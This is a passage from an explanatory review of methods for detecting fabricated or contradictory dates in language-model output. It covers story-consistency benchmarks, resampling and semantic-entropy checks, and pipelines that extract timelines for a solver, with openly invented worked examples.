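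A stricter test gives almost the opposite impression of the GPT-5.6 family. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write interactive stories of up to 20 steps. At each step, a simulated player chose an action and the model continued the story. Three model judges read each step and could report a contradiction only if the earlier text clearly established a fact, the new text clearly conflicted with it, and nothing explained the change. A contradiction counted only if at least two judges agreed.

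GPT-5.6 Sol had the best consistency score, 99.0 out of 100, meaning that an average of about 99% of its stories were still free of contradictions over the 20 steps. The 12 models, some of them small and old, averaged about 81. To validate the judges, Chen and colleagues had people label 120 stories with no planted errors. The judges' majority agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, a result that doesn't depend on planted errors being like accidental ones.

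When the judges agreed on the type of contradiction, conflicts about time were the most common. Among the six leading models, 56% of the contradictions found by step 20 appeared after step 10, so a test half as long would have missed most of them.

The two studies suggest very different rates of timeline errors, but their results don't strictly conflict, because they used different variants of GPT-5.6 and different kinds of story. Comparisons between models within a study are more reliable than any of the absolute rates.

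### From fiction to fabrication

Fiction can show how well a model keeps a timeline consistent, but not whether its factual claims are true. Error rates in stories still give a rough estimate of how many fabricated biographies contain a contradiction that a checker could find.

At the rate reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.128 timeline errors per 10,000 words, about one in 150 life stories of 500 words would contain an error. At the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.5 per 10,000 words, about one in 13 would. Even at the higher rate, more than 90% of fabricated stories would contain no contradiction, so no checker could catch them by their dates alone.

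The real share could be higher, because biographies contain more dates than novels. Ellery's biography gives five years and an age in four sentences, while a short story may never give the year. But errors could also be rarer, because the conflicting dates in ConStory-Bench were typically thousands of words apart, whereas the year of birth in a short biography is only a few lines above the rest of the text.

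Forgetting seems to explain some of the errors in long stories. Wan and Chen built a writing program that keeps structured notes on characters and past events and can look up earlier chapters. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced timeline and plot errors from 3.30 to 2.10 per 10,000 words, although the model hardly ever corrected what it had already written, though it could. With GPT-5.6 Luna, errors fell less, from 3.10 to 2.67. Chen and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding notes when the model could already see the whole story, as a model writing a short biography can.

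Fabrications may also contain a kind of contradiction that pure fiction doesn't, because they can mix true dates with invented ones. A novelist can choose every date to fit the others. A model asked about a real but obscure person may give the correct year of birth and invent career dates that may not fit it. Stories about imaginary people can't show how often this happens.

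## Asking a model again and comparing its answers

A fabricated biography can be free of contradictions and still conflict with what the same model writes when asked again. The resampling check looks for these conflicts, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It assumes that learned details stay the same across answers while fabricated ones change.

Comparing dates across separate answers works even when each answer contains too few dates for a timeline check. If two answers about the same person give different years of birth, at least one year is wrong. Common names can cause false alarms because the answers may be about different people.

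When people tell a story twice, changes between the versions are weak evidence of whether they are lying, partly because liars try to repeat themselves exactly. A model can't try to match its earlier answer if the new conversation contains nothing from the old one. But the check only works if there is some randomness in how the model generates its answers. Most models have a setting called temperature, and at a temperature of 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so asking the same question again produces much the same answer whether it is right or wrong.

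### Trigger, detect, revise

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, developed a three-step method that checks a text sentence by sentence. In one example, ChatGPT described William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT, and wrote that he was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States.

The first step is to trigger a contradiction. A small program reduces the sentence to a subject ("he"), a relation ("was born") and the remaining detail. It shows ChatGPT the preceding text, the subject and the relation, and asks for a new sentence that fills in the detail. ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960. The wording of the request matters because a model asked to rephrase the original sentence would probably repeat 1955, and one asked only to continue the text might write about Freeman's career.

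A second prompt gives a model both sentences and instructs it to explain whether they conflict, then answer yes or no. A third prompt instructs a model to remove the conflicting information, which in this case produced a sentence saying that Freeman was born in the United States. The program goes through the whole text up to three times and deletes any sentence that still causes a conflict.

Wikipedia gives Freeman's year of birth as 1957, so both of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The revised sentence is true only because it no longer gives a year.

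Mündler and colleagues tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models. ChatGPT did all the detecting:

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences contradicted by a new version | Contradictions that online sources couldn't settle | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 0.79 |

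The 17.7% is the share of ChatGPT's sentences that it contradicted when it had to write them again, not the share that contradict something else in the same text. An average description had 9.6 sentences, so ChatGPT contradicted about 1.7 sentences per description, but somebody reading only the original would not have seen any of those contradictions. Mündler and colleagues leave conflicts between sentences in different parts of a text to future work.

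The F1 scores measure only how well ChatGPT recognised contradictory pairs once the first step had produced them. If a model gives the same wrong year twice, there is no contradictory pair to recognise, so the error doesn't lower recall.

In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false, as with Freeman, so choosing either one would have left an error in the text. In the other 36.9%, one sentence was true, so removing the conflicting detail could delete a correct date.

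The researchers couldn't settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or the wider web. The method works without an external record, which is a good reason to use it for obscure people. Its main drawback in 2023 was computation, because detection took about 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, although this cost only four cents at the time.

### Questions about a book that may not exist

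Besides asking for the same fact twice, researchers can get a second answer with a method borrowed from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each model list 1,000 titles of books and papers on computer science topics. An exact-match web search showed that GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and Llama 2 13B 77%.

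The researchers then tested whether each model could identify the titles it had made up. They asked it directly whether a title existed. They also asked indirectly, by having the model say who wrote the paper in three separate conversations and then estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. When asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, a model named four authors in one conversation and three entirely different ones in another.

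The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect questions scored 0.88, meaning they ranked an invented title and a real one in the wrong order about 12% of the time. The best direct question did about as well, at 0.89. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model.

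Some made-up references produced consistent answers. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the title suggested their names. The method can also flag a real paper as fabricated if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

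Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking about the year as well, though a real paper may appear at a conference one year and in a journal the next. A year of birth doesn't have this problem. They didn't test biographies, but the design carries over easily. Suppose a model has written about Margaret Ellery, and somebody asks it these questions in three new conversations:

| Question | Answer (made up for this example) | Year of birth it implies |
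|---|---|---|
| When was Dr Margaret Ellery of Whitby born? | 1921 | 1921 |
| How old was she when she retired in 1986? | 71 | 1914 or 1915 |
| How old was she when her son was born in 1947? | 29 | 1917 or 1918 |

Each answer is possible by itself, and each gives a different fact. Comparing them takes the same subtraction as a timeline check, but the questions supply the second and third dates that a text may lack. Masip and colleagues had an interviewer ask liars unexpected questions for a similar reason.

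Indirect questions are easy to get wrong, however. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) have a model write questions to check its own draft. In one illustration, the draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They present this as an inconsistency the method should detect, but both dates are correct, because Texas was an independent republic in between.

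### Twenty versions of the same biography

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested resampling on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Of the 1,908 sentences in these articles, all labelled by hand, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% were entirely invented.

For each article, GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions from the same prompt. In the most successful variant of the method, ChatGPT checks whether each new version supports each original sentence. A sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it. If only three of the 20 versions support the statement that a man was born in 1921, the statement scores 17/20, or 0.85.

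The researchers also ran this check with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the 20 versions, which turns it into a comparison with an external record. The scores below are roughly the average precision, out of 100, as the threshold for an alarm varies:

| Task | Random guessing | 20 new versions | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences containing anything false | 73.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
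| Find accurate sentences | 27.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Find wholly invented sentences in partly true articles | 29.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 |

Flagging sentences at random would have scored 73.0, because 73% of them were false, so the 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. The external record did clearly better on the last task, which is closer to checking a biography that mixes fact and invention.

Resampling was better at judging whole articles. The average score of an article's sentences had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels when 20 new versions were used, and 0.76 with only four. A variant that needs much less computation looks for the word in each sentence that is rarest across all the versions, so a year of birth that appears only once would stand out.

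This method penalises omissions as well as contradictions. A version that leaves out a prize doesn't support the claim that someone won it in 1968. A true but minor detail can therefore get a bad score because the model rarely includes it. Asking a specific question avoids this problem.

### Measuring disagreement about a birth year

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask specific questions and measure how widely the answers spread. Ordinary entropy, which Li and colleagues measured in stories, treats "1921" and "She was born in 1921" as different outputs. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. If *P*(*C*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *C*, then

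semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) log₂ *P*(*C*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full method calculates *P*(*C*) from the model's token probabilities. If a company doesn't release those, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birth ten times, and four answers say 1921, three say 1915, two say 1918 and one says 1923. The semantic entropy is then

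−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

If all ten answers were 1921, their entropy would be 0 bits. Nine answers of 1921 and one of 1912 would give 0.47 bits, and ten different years would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

This measure handles dates poorly. When a model dated the launch of a television service, some answers said 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The grouping step separated them because a year doesn't imply a particular day, so the method reported uncertainty where there was none. If five of ten answers gave the same full date in 1921 and the other five gave only the year, this mistake would produce 1 bit of uncertainty. The measure also ignores the size of a disagreement, so it treats 1921 and 1922 as no closer than 1921 and 1821.

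Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on short questions across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. The researchers also applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 separate claims, of which 45 were false. It wrote six questions for each claim and answered each question three times. The program calculated the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged the results over the six questions. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

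Including the original claim in the comparison is important because the new answers can agree with each other and still contradict it. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a 2026 study of how errors build up, uses an adaptation that sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

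### Errors that come back every time

Resampling can't catch an error that the model repeats in every answer. If a model gives a particular wrong year with probability *p*, all *n* answers give that year with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9, three answers agree on the wrong year 73% of the time and ten agree 35% of the time. With *p* = 0.99, ten agree 90% of the time, so asking more times hardly helps.

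In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors where a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this holds for other models, resampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

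For four models on two sets of questions, semantic entropy had AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied when the model was asked again, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that the model repeated. The low scores follow almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. A repeated error has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so those correct answers can look more suspicious than the errors.

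A second model can help catch errors that the first one repeats. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same one. Tan and colleagues took a detector that reads a model's internal state and added the internal state of a second model, which raised its scores on repeated errors in every test. Ordinary users can't see internal states, but they can ask another company's chatbot the same question. Doing so would have exposed a problem with the answers about Kalai's dissertation, which three chatbots assigned to three different universities.

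A model often repeats a wrong answer when its training text contains the mistake. If many websites copy the same wrong year of birth, a model will learn it as firmly as a correct one. Under Ravichander and colleagues' definition, such an error isn't a fabrication. But fabrications can repeat too. GPT-4 invented an operations research textbook and gave it the same authors every time. A model might also keep saying that an invented Victorian clergyman attended Oxford, because Oxford is the obvious guess.

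### Errors that a different wording corrects

Changing the wording of the question is a stronger test than repeating it. In a study from October 2026, Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then tried other wordings, instructions and sampling settings on those they got wrong. They sorted the errors by whether any of these changes produced the right answer. The shares below are for about ten rewordings per question:

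| What happened to the wrong answers | Model told only to answer | Model also told it could say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one variation gave the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Always wrong and never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, but uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for cases where a model always answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues use it for almost the opposite, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

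The 36% is the share of errors that stayed wrong under every rewording, which differs from the share that resampling would miss. A model that gives ten different wrong birthdays is always wrong, but comparing its answers would reveal the problem. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, 34% of the always-wrong errors and 36% of the correctable ones, though individual detectors varied widely. The always-wrong share could also fall with more rewordings, since one of them might produce the right answer.

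Even when an error was correctable, typically only about one rewording in six or eight produced the right answer. Disagreement among the answers can show that something is wrong, but a majority vote would usually pick a false answer.

The change between the two columns may be the most useful result for someone checking a biography. Adding one line to the instructions turned most of the always-wrong errors into admissions of uncertainty. The few that remained were harder to catch, and the detectors missed half of them. Both models are small, so leading models may behave differently.

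### Comparisons of detectors in 2026

Resampling has scored lower in recent tests than in the original papers. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and the best imitation of SelfCheckGPT had 0.58. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other measures reached 0.82 in its best run. The *BEACON* researchers designed the combined detector, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the older methods' scores are still strikingly low.

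Repeated errors may explain part of the drop from Farquhar and colleagues' 0.79. When a test includes both repeated and varying errors, its overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. In Tan and colleagues' results, semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones. With those scores, the overall AUROC would be 0.79 if about a fifth of the errors were repeated and 0.60 if about two thirds were. Differences in models and questions could equally be responsible for the drop.

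*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on 600 answers from four very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Having the model judge its own answer scored highest, at 0.69, followed by comparing five samples, at 0.64. Semantic entropy gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. A threshold chosen on one model could therefore do more harm than good on another.

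The length of answers can distort such rankings too. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, cite earlier work showing that measuring length alone can match complicated detectors in standard automatic tests. When they controlled for length in their own experiments, which used models' internal signals, some scores fell by up to 0.28. A bare date and a paragraph of biography may therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to their truth.

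### When the story is already in the conversation

All these methods try to find out what a model has learned about the world. A real person's year of birth may appear many times in the training text, and separate answers then agree because they draw on the same learned fact. But if the model has just written that Margaret Ellery was born in 1921, and somebody asks in the same conversation when she was born, it can copy the year from what it wrote earlier, so even a hundred matching answers would not show that it learned the year in training.

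Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this effect by asking Llama 65B for lists, such as politicians born in a particular city. Only 17% of the names in its first answers were right. This rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered its checking questions in a single pass, with its first answer in view, and to 36% when it answered them without seeing its first answer. They explain that models tend to repeat fabrications already in their context. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a paper from the same year, found that GPT-4 often justified wrong answers with claims that it rejected in a separate conversation. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on examples in which they answer a checking question without seeing their first answer.

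Mündler and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both hide the claim they are checking but leave the earlier text in view. When the claim is a date or an age, the model can sometimes calculate it from that text, so the check may only test whether the claim fits the rest of the timeline. Given Ellery's birth year of 1921, a model would probably put her age at retirement in 1986 at 64 or 65. That conflicts with the original 71, so the resampling check would catch the same error as a timeline check. In the consistent version of Colin Ashby's story, he was born in 1950, entered university at 19 and graduated four years later. Given those details, the model would put his graduation in 1973 nearly every time, so the invented date would pass because it fits the arithmetic.

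A new conversation solves this problem only if the question doesn't repeat details from the story. "When was Margaret Ellery born?" reveals little, but may not make clear which Margaret Ellery is meant. Adding that she opened a practice in Whitby in 1939 identifies her, but also lets the model estimate that she was born around 1910. Several answers could then roughly agree even if the model has no information about her.

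A model may also reply that it has no information about her. Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers are refusals like this. This is sensible, because a model that wrote four sentences about a doctor but can give no information about her in a new conversation probably invented what it wrote.

Many fabricated anecdotes don't name anyone. If a model writes about "a patient in Leeds" who waited from 1974 to 1981 for a diagnosis, you can't ask about the same patient in a new conversation without retelling the story, so the only dates you can compare are those in the text.

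## Extracting a timeline and checking it by program

An anecdote that names nobody can be checked only against its own dates. The tests on stories showed that a model judging a whole text in one pass misses some contradictions and reports others that aren't there. Researchers have tried dividing the work instead. A language model lists the events and what the text says about their timing, a program converts this into numbers, and a solver tests whether all of it can be true together. The solver can find any contradiction among the claims it receives by searching for negative cycles, so the main risk is that those claims don't match the text.

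### From sentences to dates

This invented anecdote has a consistent timeline:

> A patient in Leeds first reported the pain in 1974, when she was 30. Her mother had died of the same illness when the patient was 12. Two years later, a surgeon removed the wrong kidney. She finally received the correct diagnosis in 1981.

Most readers will put the mother's death in the mid-1950s and the operation in 1976. *TimelineAgent* (2026), a system that builds timelines from several documents, has a model date events in small steps. The model first identifies verb tenses, time expressions and words that signal order. It then works out what the relative expressions refer to, calculates the dates and writes them in a standard form. Finally, it groups mentions of the same event in different documents.

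A mistake in any of these steps can make the anecdote look impossible:

| What the model gets wrong | What the solver receives |
|---|---|
| It takes "she" in the last sentence to be the mother | The mother gets a diagnosis about 25 years after her death |
| It counts "two years later" from the mother's death | The operation happens in the late 1950s, long before the patient reports any pain |
| It reads the flashback ("had died") as the next event | The mother dies after 1974, when the patient is both 12 and at least 30 |

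Extraction mistakes can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the last sentence added that the patient had waited nine years since first reporting the pain, although 1974 and 1981 are only seven years apart. If the model counted the nine years from an earlier, undated symptom, the solver would find no contradiction.

People find relative dates hard too. Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Time Tells*, asked models and three human annotators to order sentences from Wikipedia-style biographies. When the passages kept their original dates, DeepSeek-Reasoner got 63% of the orders exactly right and each annotator got 56%. When phrases such as "eight years later" replaced some of the dates, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 60%, while the annotators' scores fell more sharply. The first set had only 30 passages and the second had 70, so small differences mean little.

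Some of the replacement phrases referred to other events. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, "August 2024" became "the end of 47th Olympics", but the Paris Games that summer were the 33rd. A program that took the phrase literally would put the event in 2080.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Once a model has found the right numbers, a program can do the calculation. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested this with questions across six calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date a few days or weeks later in another. Six models averaged 34.5% without tools, and the reasoning model o1 scored 59%.

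The researchers then built an agent in which GPT-4o writes a short program that can call a calendar converter, then turns the program's output into an answer. The agent got 95.31% of the questions right. GPT-4o with web search got only 44% right, so search was no substitute for calculation. Most of the agent's errors came from code that failed to run or contained a small logical mistake.

The agent used the same converter that produced the official answers, so any mistake in the converter would have counted as correct. That is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the result is good evidence that code can handle the arithmetic in a timeline check, such as converting Hijri ages before comparing them with Gregorian dates. But the model would first have to notice which calendar the text was using, and Miao and colleagues' questions didn't test this because they always named the calendar.

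*Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck* (Tran, 2026) argues that reading is generally the harder part. Tran's system correctly answered all 4,000 date-arithmetic questions in one test when given the events in a correct, structured form. It scored 75.1% on a broader set of questions with noise added. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure reading errors alone.

### Thirteen ways for two events to relate

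Many stories give the order of events but few dates. In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen described 13 relations that cover every way two stretches of time can be arranged. The table shows seven of them, with examples from an expanded biography of Margaret Ellery. The other six are the first six rows with X and Y swapped, such as "after" for "before".

| Relation | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
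| X before Y | X ends before Y starts | She finished her training (X) months before she began running the practice (Y) |
| X meets Y | X ends exactly when Y starts | Her hospital job (X) lasted until the day she took over the practice (Y) |
| X overlaps Y | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and Y ends last | She was still running the practice (X) when she joined the council (Y), and she left the council after retiring |
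| X starts Y | They start together and X ends first | She had a partner (X) for the first five years of the practice (Y) |
| X during Y | X starts after Y and ends before it | Her son went to school (X) while she ran the practice (Y) |
| X finishes Y | They end together and X starts last | She worked part-time (X) for her last three years at the practice (Y) |
| X equals Y | They start and end together | She sat on a hospital board (X) for exactly as long as she ran the practice (Y) |

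Each relation fixes the order of the four endpoints, so a program can test a whole set of relations by looking only at points in time. Suppose a text says that Ellery's hospital job lasted until her army service began, that her army service lasted until she opened the practice, and that her hospital job lasted until she opened the practice. Then

end of hospital job = start of army service
end of army service = start of practice
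end of hospital job = start of practice

It follows that her army service started and ended at the same moment, which is impossible for something that took time.

The program finds such problems by merging endpoints that must be equal, drawing an arrow from each earlier point to each later one, and looking for a loop, which would mean that a moment came before itself. This resembles the search for negative cycles but needs no dates or durations. The method is fast and exact as long as each pair of events has one definite relation.

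### Asking models for every relation in a story

In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues tested whether models can read these relations from a text. They wrote 360 passages, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, with a median of 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month. The researchers recorded the correct relation by hand for all 101,880 pairs of events.

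They gave five inexpensive models each passage and a list of its events, and asked for a grid with a row and a column for every event. Each pair of events therefore appears twice, once in each direction, and the scores use only one of the two. All the model calls together cost $8.84.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations. Rare relations count as much as common ones, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. The last row shows the results for a program that always answers "before".

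| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 60% | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 48% | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 58% | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 35% | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 2% | 0.049 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 100% | 0.607 |

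No model matched the overall accuracy of always answering "before", mainly because so many of their answers were unusable. For a passage with 17 events, each row of the grid needs 17 symbols. If a model writes 18, the scoring program can't match symbols to events, so it discards the row. It discarded 18% of DeepSeek's rows and 33% of GPT-6-Luna's. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by one symbol.

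Long passages caused most of the loss. DeepSeek answered at least 97% of pairs in passages with up to 15 events, but only 34% in passages with more than 40, where GPT-6-Luna fell to 10%.

The researchers later wrote a second program, a recovery parser, to rescue part of the faulty rows. Suppose the row for the first of six events should have six symbols but has seven, where "<" means before and ">" means after:

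– < < < < < >

When the parser counts from the left, it assigns "<" to the second through sixth events. When it counts from the right, it assigns "<" to the second through fifth and ">" to the sixth. It keeps the four answers that are the same in both counts and leaves the sixth blank. It then uses the model's answer for the same pair in the other direction to fill blanks where it can.

This raised DeepSeek's response rate to 84% of pairs and its macro-F1 to 0.301. Its accuracy was then about the same as that of always answering "before". Much of the apparent failure was therefore a problem with the output format. A practical checker could probably avoid this problem by asking for a list of dated claims instead of a huge grid.

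The models also misread the passages. They almost never recognised overlapping events, with F1 scores of 0.07 or less for every model. When the first event in a pair overlapped the second, DeepSeek labelled it "before" 24% of the time. In a biography, the same mistake would turn two jobs held at once into consecutive ones, and the second could then seem to start too late.

Flashbacks were also difficult, as when a story describes a job interview and only later mentions that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July". For pairs in which one event came before the other, DeepSeek was right 91% to 92% of the time if the story, the list of events or both followed the true order, but 74% of the time if both put the later event first. Gemini did badly whenever the list was in the wrong order, so it seems to have relied on the list more than on the story.

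### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Each pair appears twice in the grid, so a model's answers can contradict each other directly, such as "before" in both directions. A set of answers can also be one that no timeline could satisfy, as in the example about Ellery's army service. The table leaves out Mistral-Nemo, which gave too few usable answers.

| Source of the answers | Pairs with contradictory answers | Complete sets of answers that fit no timeline |
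|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 30 of 242 (12%) |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 84 of 222 (38%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 139 of 207 (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 95 of 114 (83%) |
| The researchers' own labels | not reported | 32 of 360 (9%) |

Sakhawat and colleagues then used a solver to repair the answers. For each passage, it searched for a consistent set of relations that kept as many of the model's answers as possible. If contradictions were a good guide to where a model had misread the story, the repairs should have made the answers more accurate.

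The solver changed accuracy on the pairs that a model had answered by at most 2.5 percentage points, and by less than 0.1 points for DeepSeek. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 6 to 14 points, almost entirely because the solver filled in pairs that the model had left blank. Writing "before" in every blank worked better, giving DeepSeek an accuracy of 0.702 compared with 0.591 for the solver.

One reason is that a contradiction doesn't show which claim is false, as with Colin Ashby's four dates. When the solver changed an answer, the change corrected a wrong answer only 22% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Another reason is that a misreading can be consistent. DeepSeek's answers almost never contradicted each other, yet a quarter of them were wrong.

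The errors also tended to cluster around the same events. In principle, a solver can correct a wrong relation between two events if the model has correctly related both to a third. This was possible for at most 4.4% of the errors on pairs two or more sentences apart, because the models usually got the neighbouring relations wrong too.

These results suggest that a timeline check built this way would raise many false alarms. The researchers didn't plant contradictions in their passages, so presumably nearly all the stories have a possible timeline. If so, almost every set of answers that fits no timeline reflects a reading error, and a checker that relied on these models would have wrongly flagged between 12% and 83% of the stories with complete answers, which were mostly the shorter ones. But a checker for biographies wouldn't need the exact relation between every two events, which should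 make its task easier.

Even careful human readers created contradictions. Every impossible triple in the researchers' own labels has the same form as the army example, with A labeled as lasting until B, B until C, and A also until C.

In the earlier illustration with 1,000 accounts, a flagged account had a 56% probability of being fabricated. Suppose that reading errors also create a contradiction in 12% of the accounts that would otherwise pass, as they seem to have done for DeepSeek. The checker then flags 50 of the 200 fabrications instead of 30, and 117 of the 800 true accounts instead of 24. The probability that a flagged account is fabricated falls to 30%.

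The experiment can't show how often reading errors hide a real contradiction, because the researchers didn't plant any for the models to miss.

### Temporal logic with facts from Wikipedia

Programs that reason about time can also generate test questions. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents Drowzee, a tool that takes facts from Wikipedia and its linked public database, Wikidata. Drowzee combines these facts using temporal logic, a formal language for statements with terms such as "until" and "within 40 years".

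For example, the Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901. The program calculates that the statement "the Victorian era is under way or will begin within 40 years" is true from 1797 (1837 − 40) to 1901, so the correct answer to a question about 1800 is yes.

Li and colleagues tested nine models, all now old, on 1,800 questions of this kind. The share of faulty responses ranged from 16.7% for GPT-4 to 39.2% for Llama 2 70B. These figures measure how often the models disagreed with an external record. The method can't check a story about an unnamed patient in Leeds, because neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata has facts about her.

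Some of the faulty responses also contradicted themselves. Claude 3.5 correctly stated that the original *Ben 10* cartoon series ran from 2005 to 2008, then concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003. A solver could reject that answer using only the dates in the response.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. The model correctly answered yes, but gave false details about both men. It claimed that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and was alive during the Second World War, which it dated from 1939 to 1945. Comparing these dates exposes the error. It also claimed that Bernacchi was born in 1876 and died in 1974. He died in 1942, but a lifespan of about 98 years is possible and nothing else in the answer conflicts with it, so a timeline check would miss the error.

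### Pipelines for real lives

No published study seems to report the precision and recall of such a pipeline at finding contradictions in biographies or other non-fiction. The closest work may be *AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system for historians on the *Shiji*, an ancient Chinese history that describes the same war in several people's biographies.

The system reads the text in nine steps, each carried out by a language model. Early steps identify people, time expressions and flashbacks. Later steps put groups of sentences in chronological order, match passages from two biographies that describe the same event, and give each sentence a range of possible months.

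To score a range, the researchers divided the number of months it shared with the experts' range by the number of months covered by either. If the experts said January to April and the system said March to June, they shared two months out of six, for a score of 33%. These are the overall scores for 244 sentences:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The nine-step system | 86.2% |
| People working without AI | 81.3% |
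| A single prompt to a model | 17.1% |

The system scored 100% when all the sentences came from one biography and 71.2% when it had to combine two. The nine steps also beat a single prompt when the researchers repeated the test with five other models. This is encouraging for timeline checks, although the test involved only six sets of passages, with one person working on each. The score measures how well the system dates events, not whether it detects contradictions. When it matches two passages to the same event, it uses the date in one to narrow the date in the other, which could hide a disagreement between them.

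The *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) also builds timelines of real lives. It looks for unexplained gaps between the ages of 18 and 65, then searches for information to fill them. A model evaluates the results by comparing each fact with text from the web, so the evaluation is a check against external records.

Some systems check what they extract for consistency, but they treat a contradiction as the model's misreading and try to correct it. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (Lin, 2026) describes a program that extracts relationships from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and checks them against fixed rules, mostly about kinship and households. When a relationship breaks a rule, the program sends the passage back to the model with an explanation. *NeSTR* (2025) has the model itself look for inconsistencies in its reasoning about time and revise that reasoning. Tran's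 system changes the extracted events until they are consistent.

Repair makes sense for a famous novel, where a misreading is a likely explanation for an impossible family tree. In a suspected fabrication, repair could remove the evidence, as correcting Ellery's year of birth would. A checker for fabrications should link each claim to the exact words in the text, reread those words when claims conflict, and report any conflict that remains. Lin's program keeps a log of relationships that still break a rule after the last attempt at repair. That log would be more useful than the finished database for catching fabrications.

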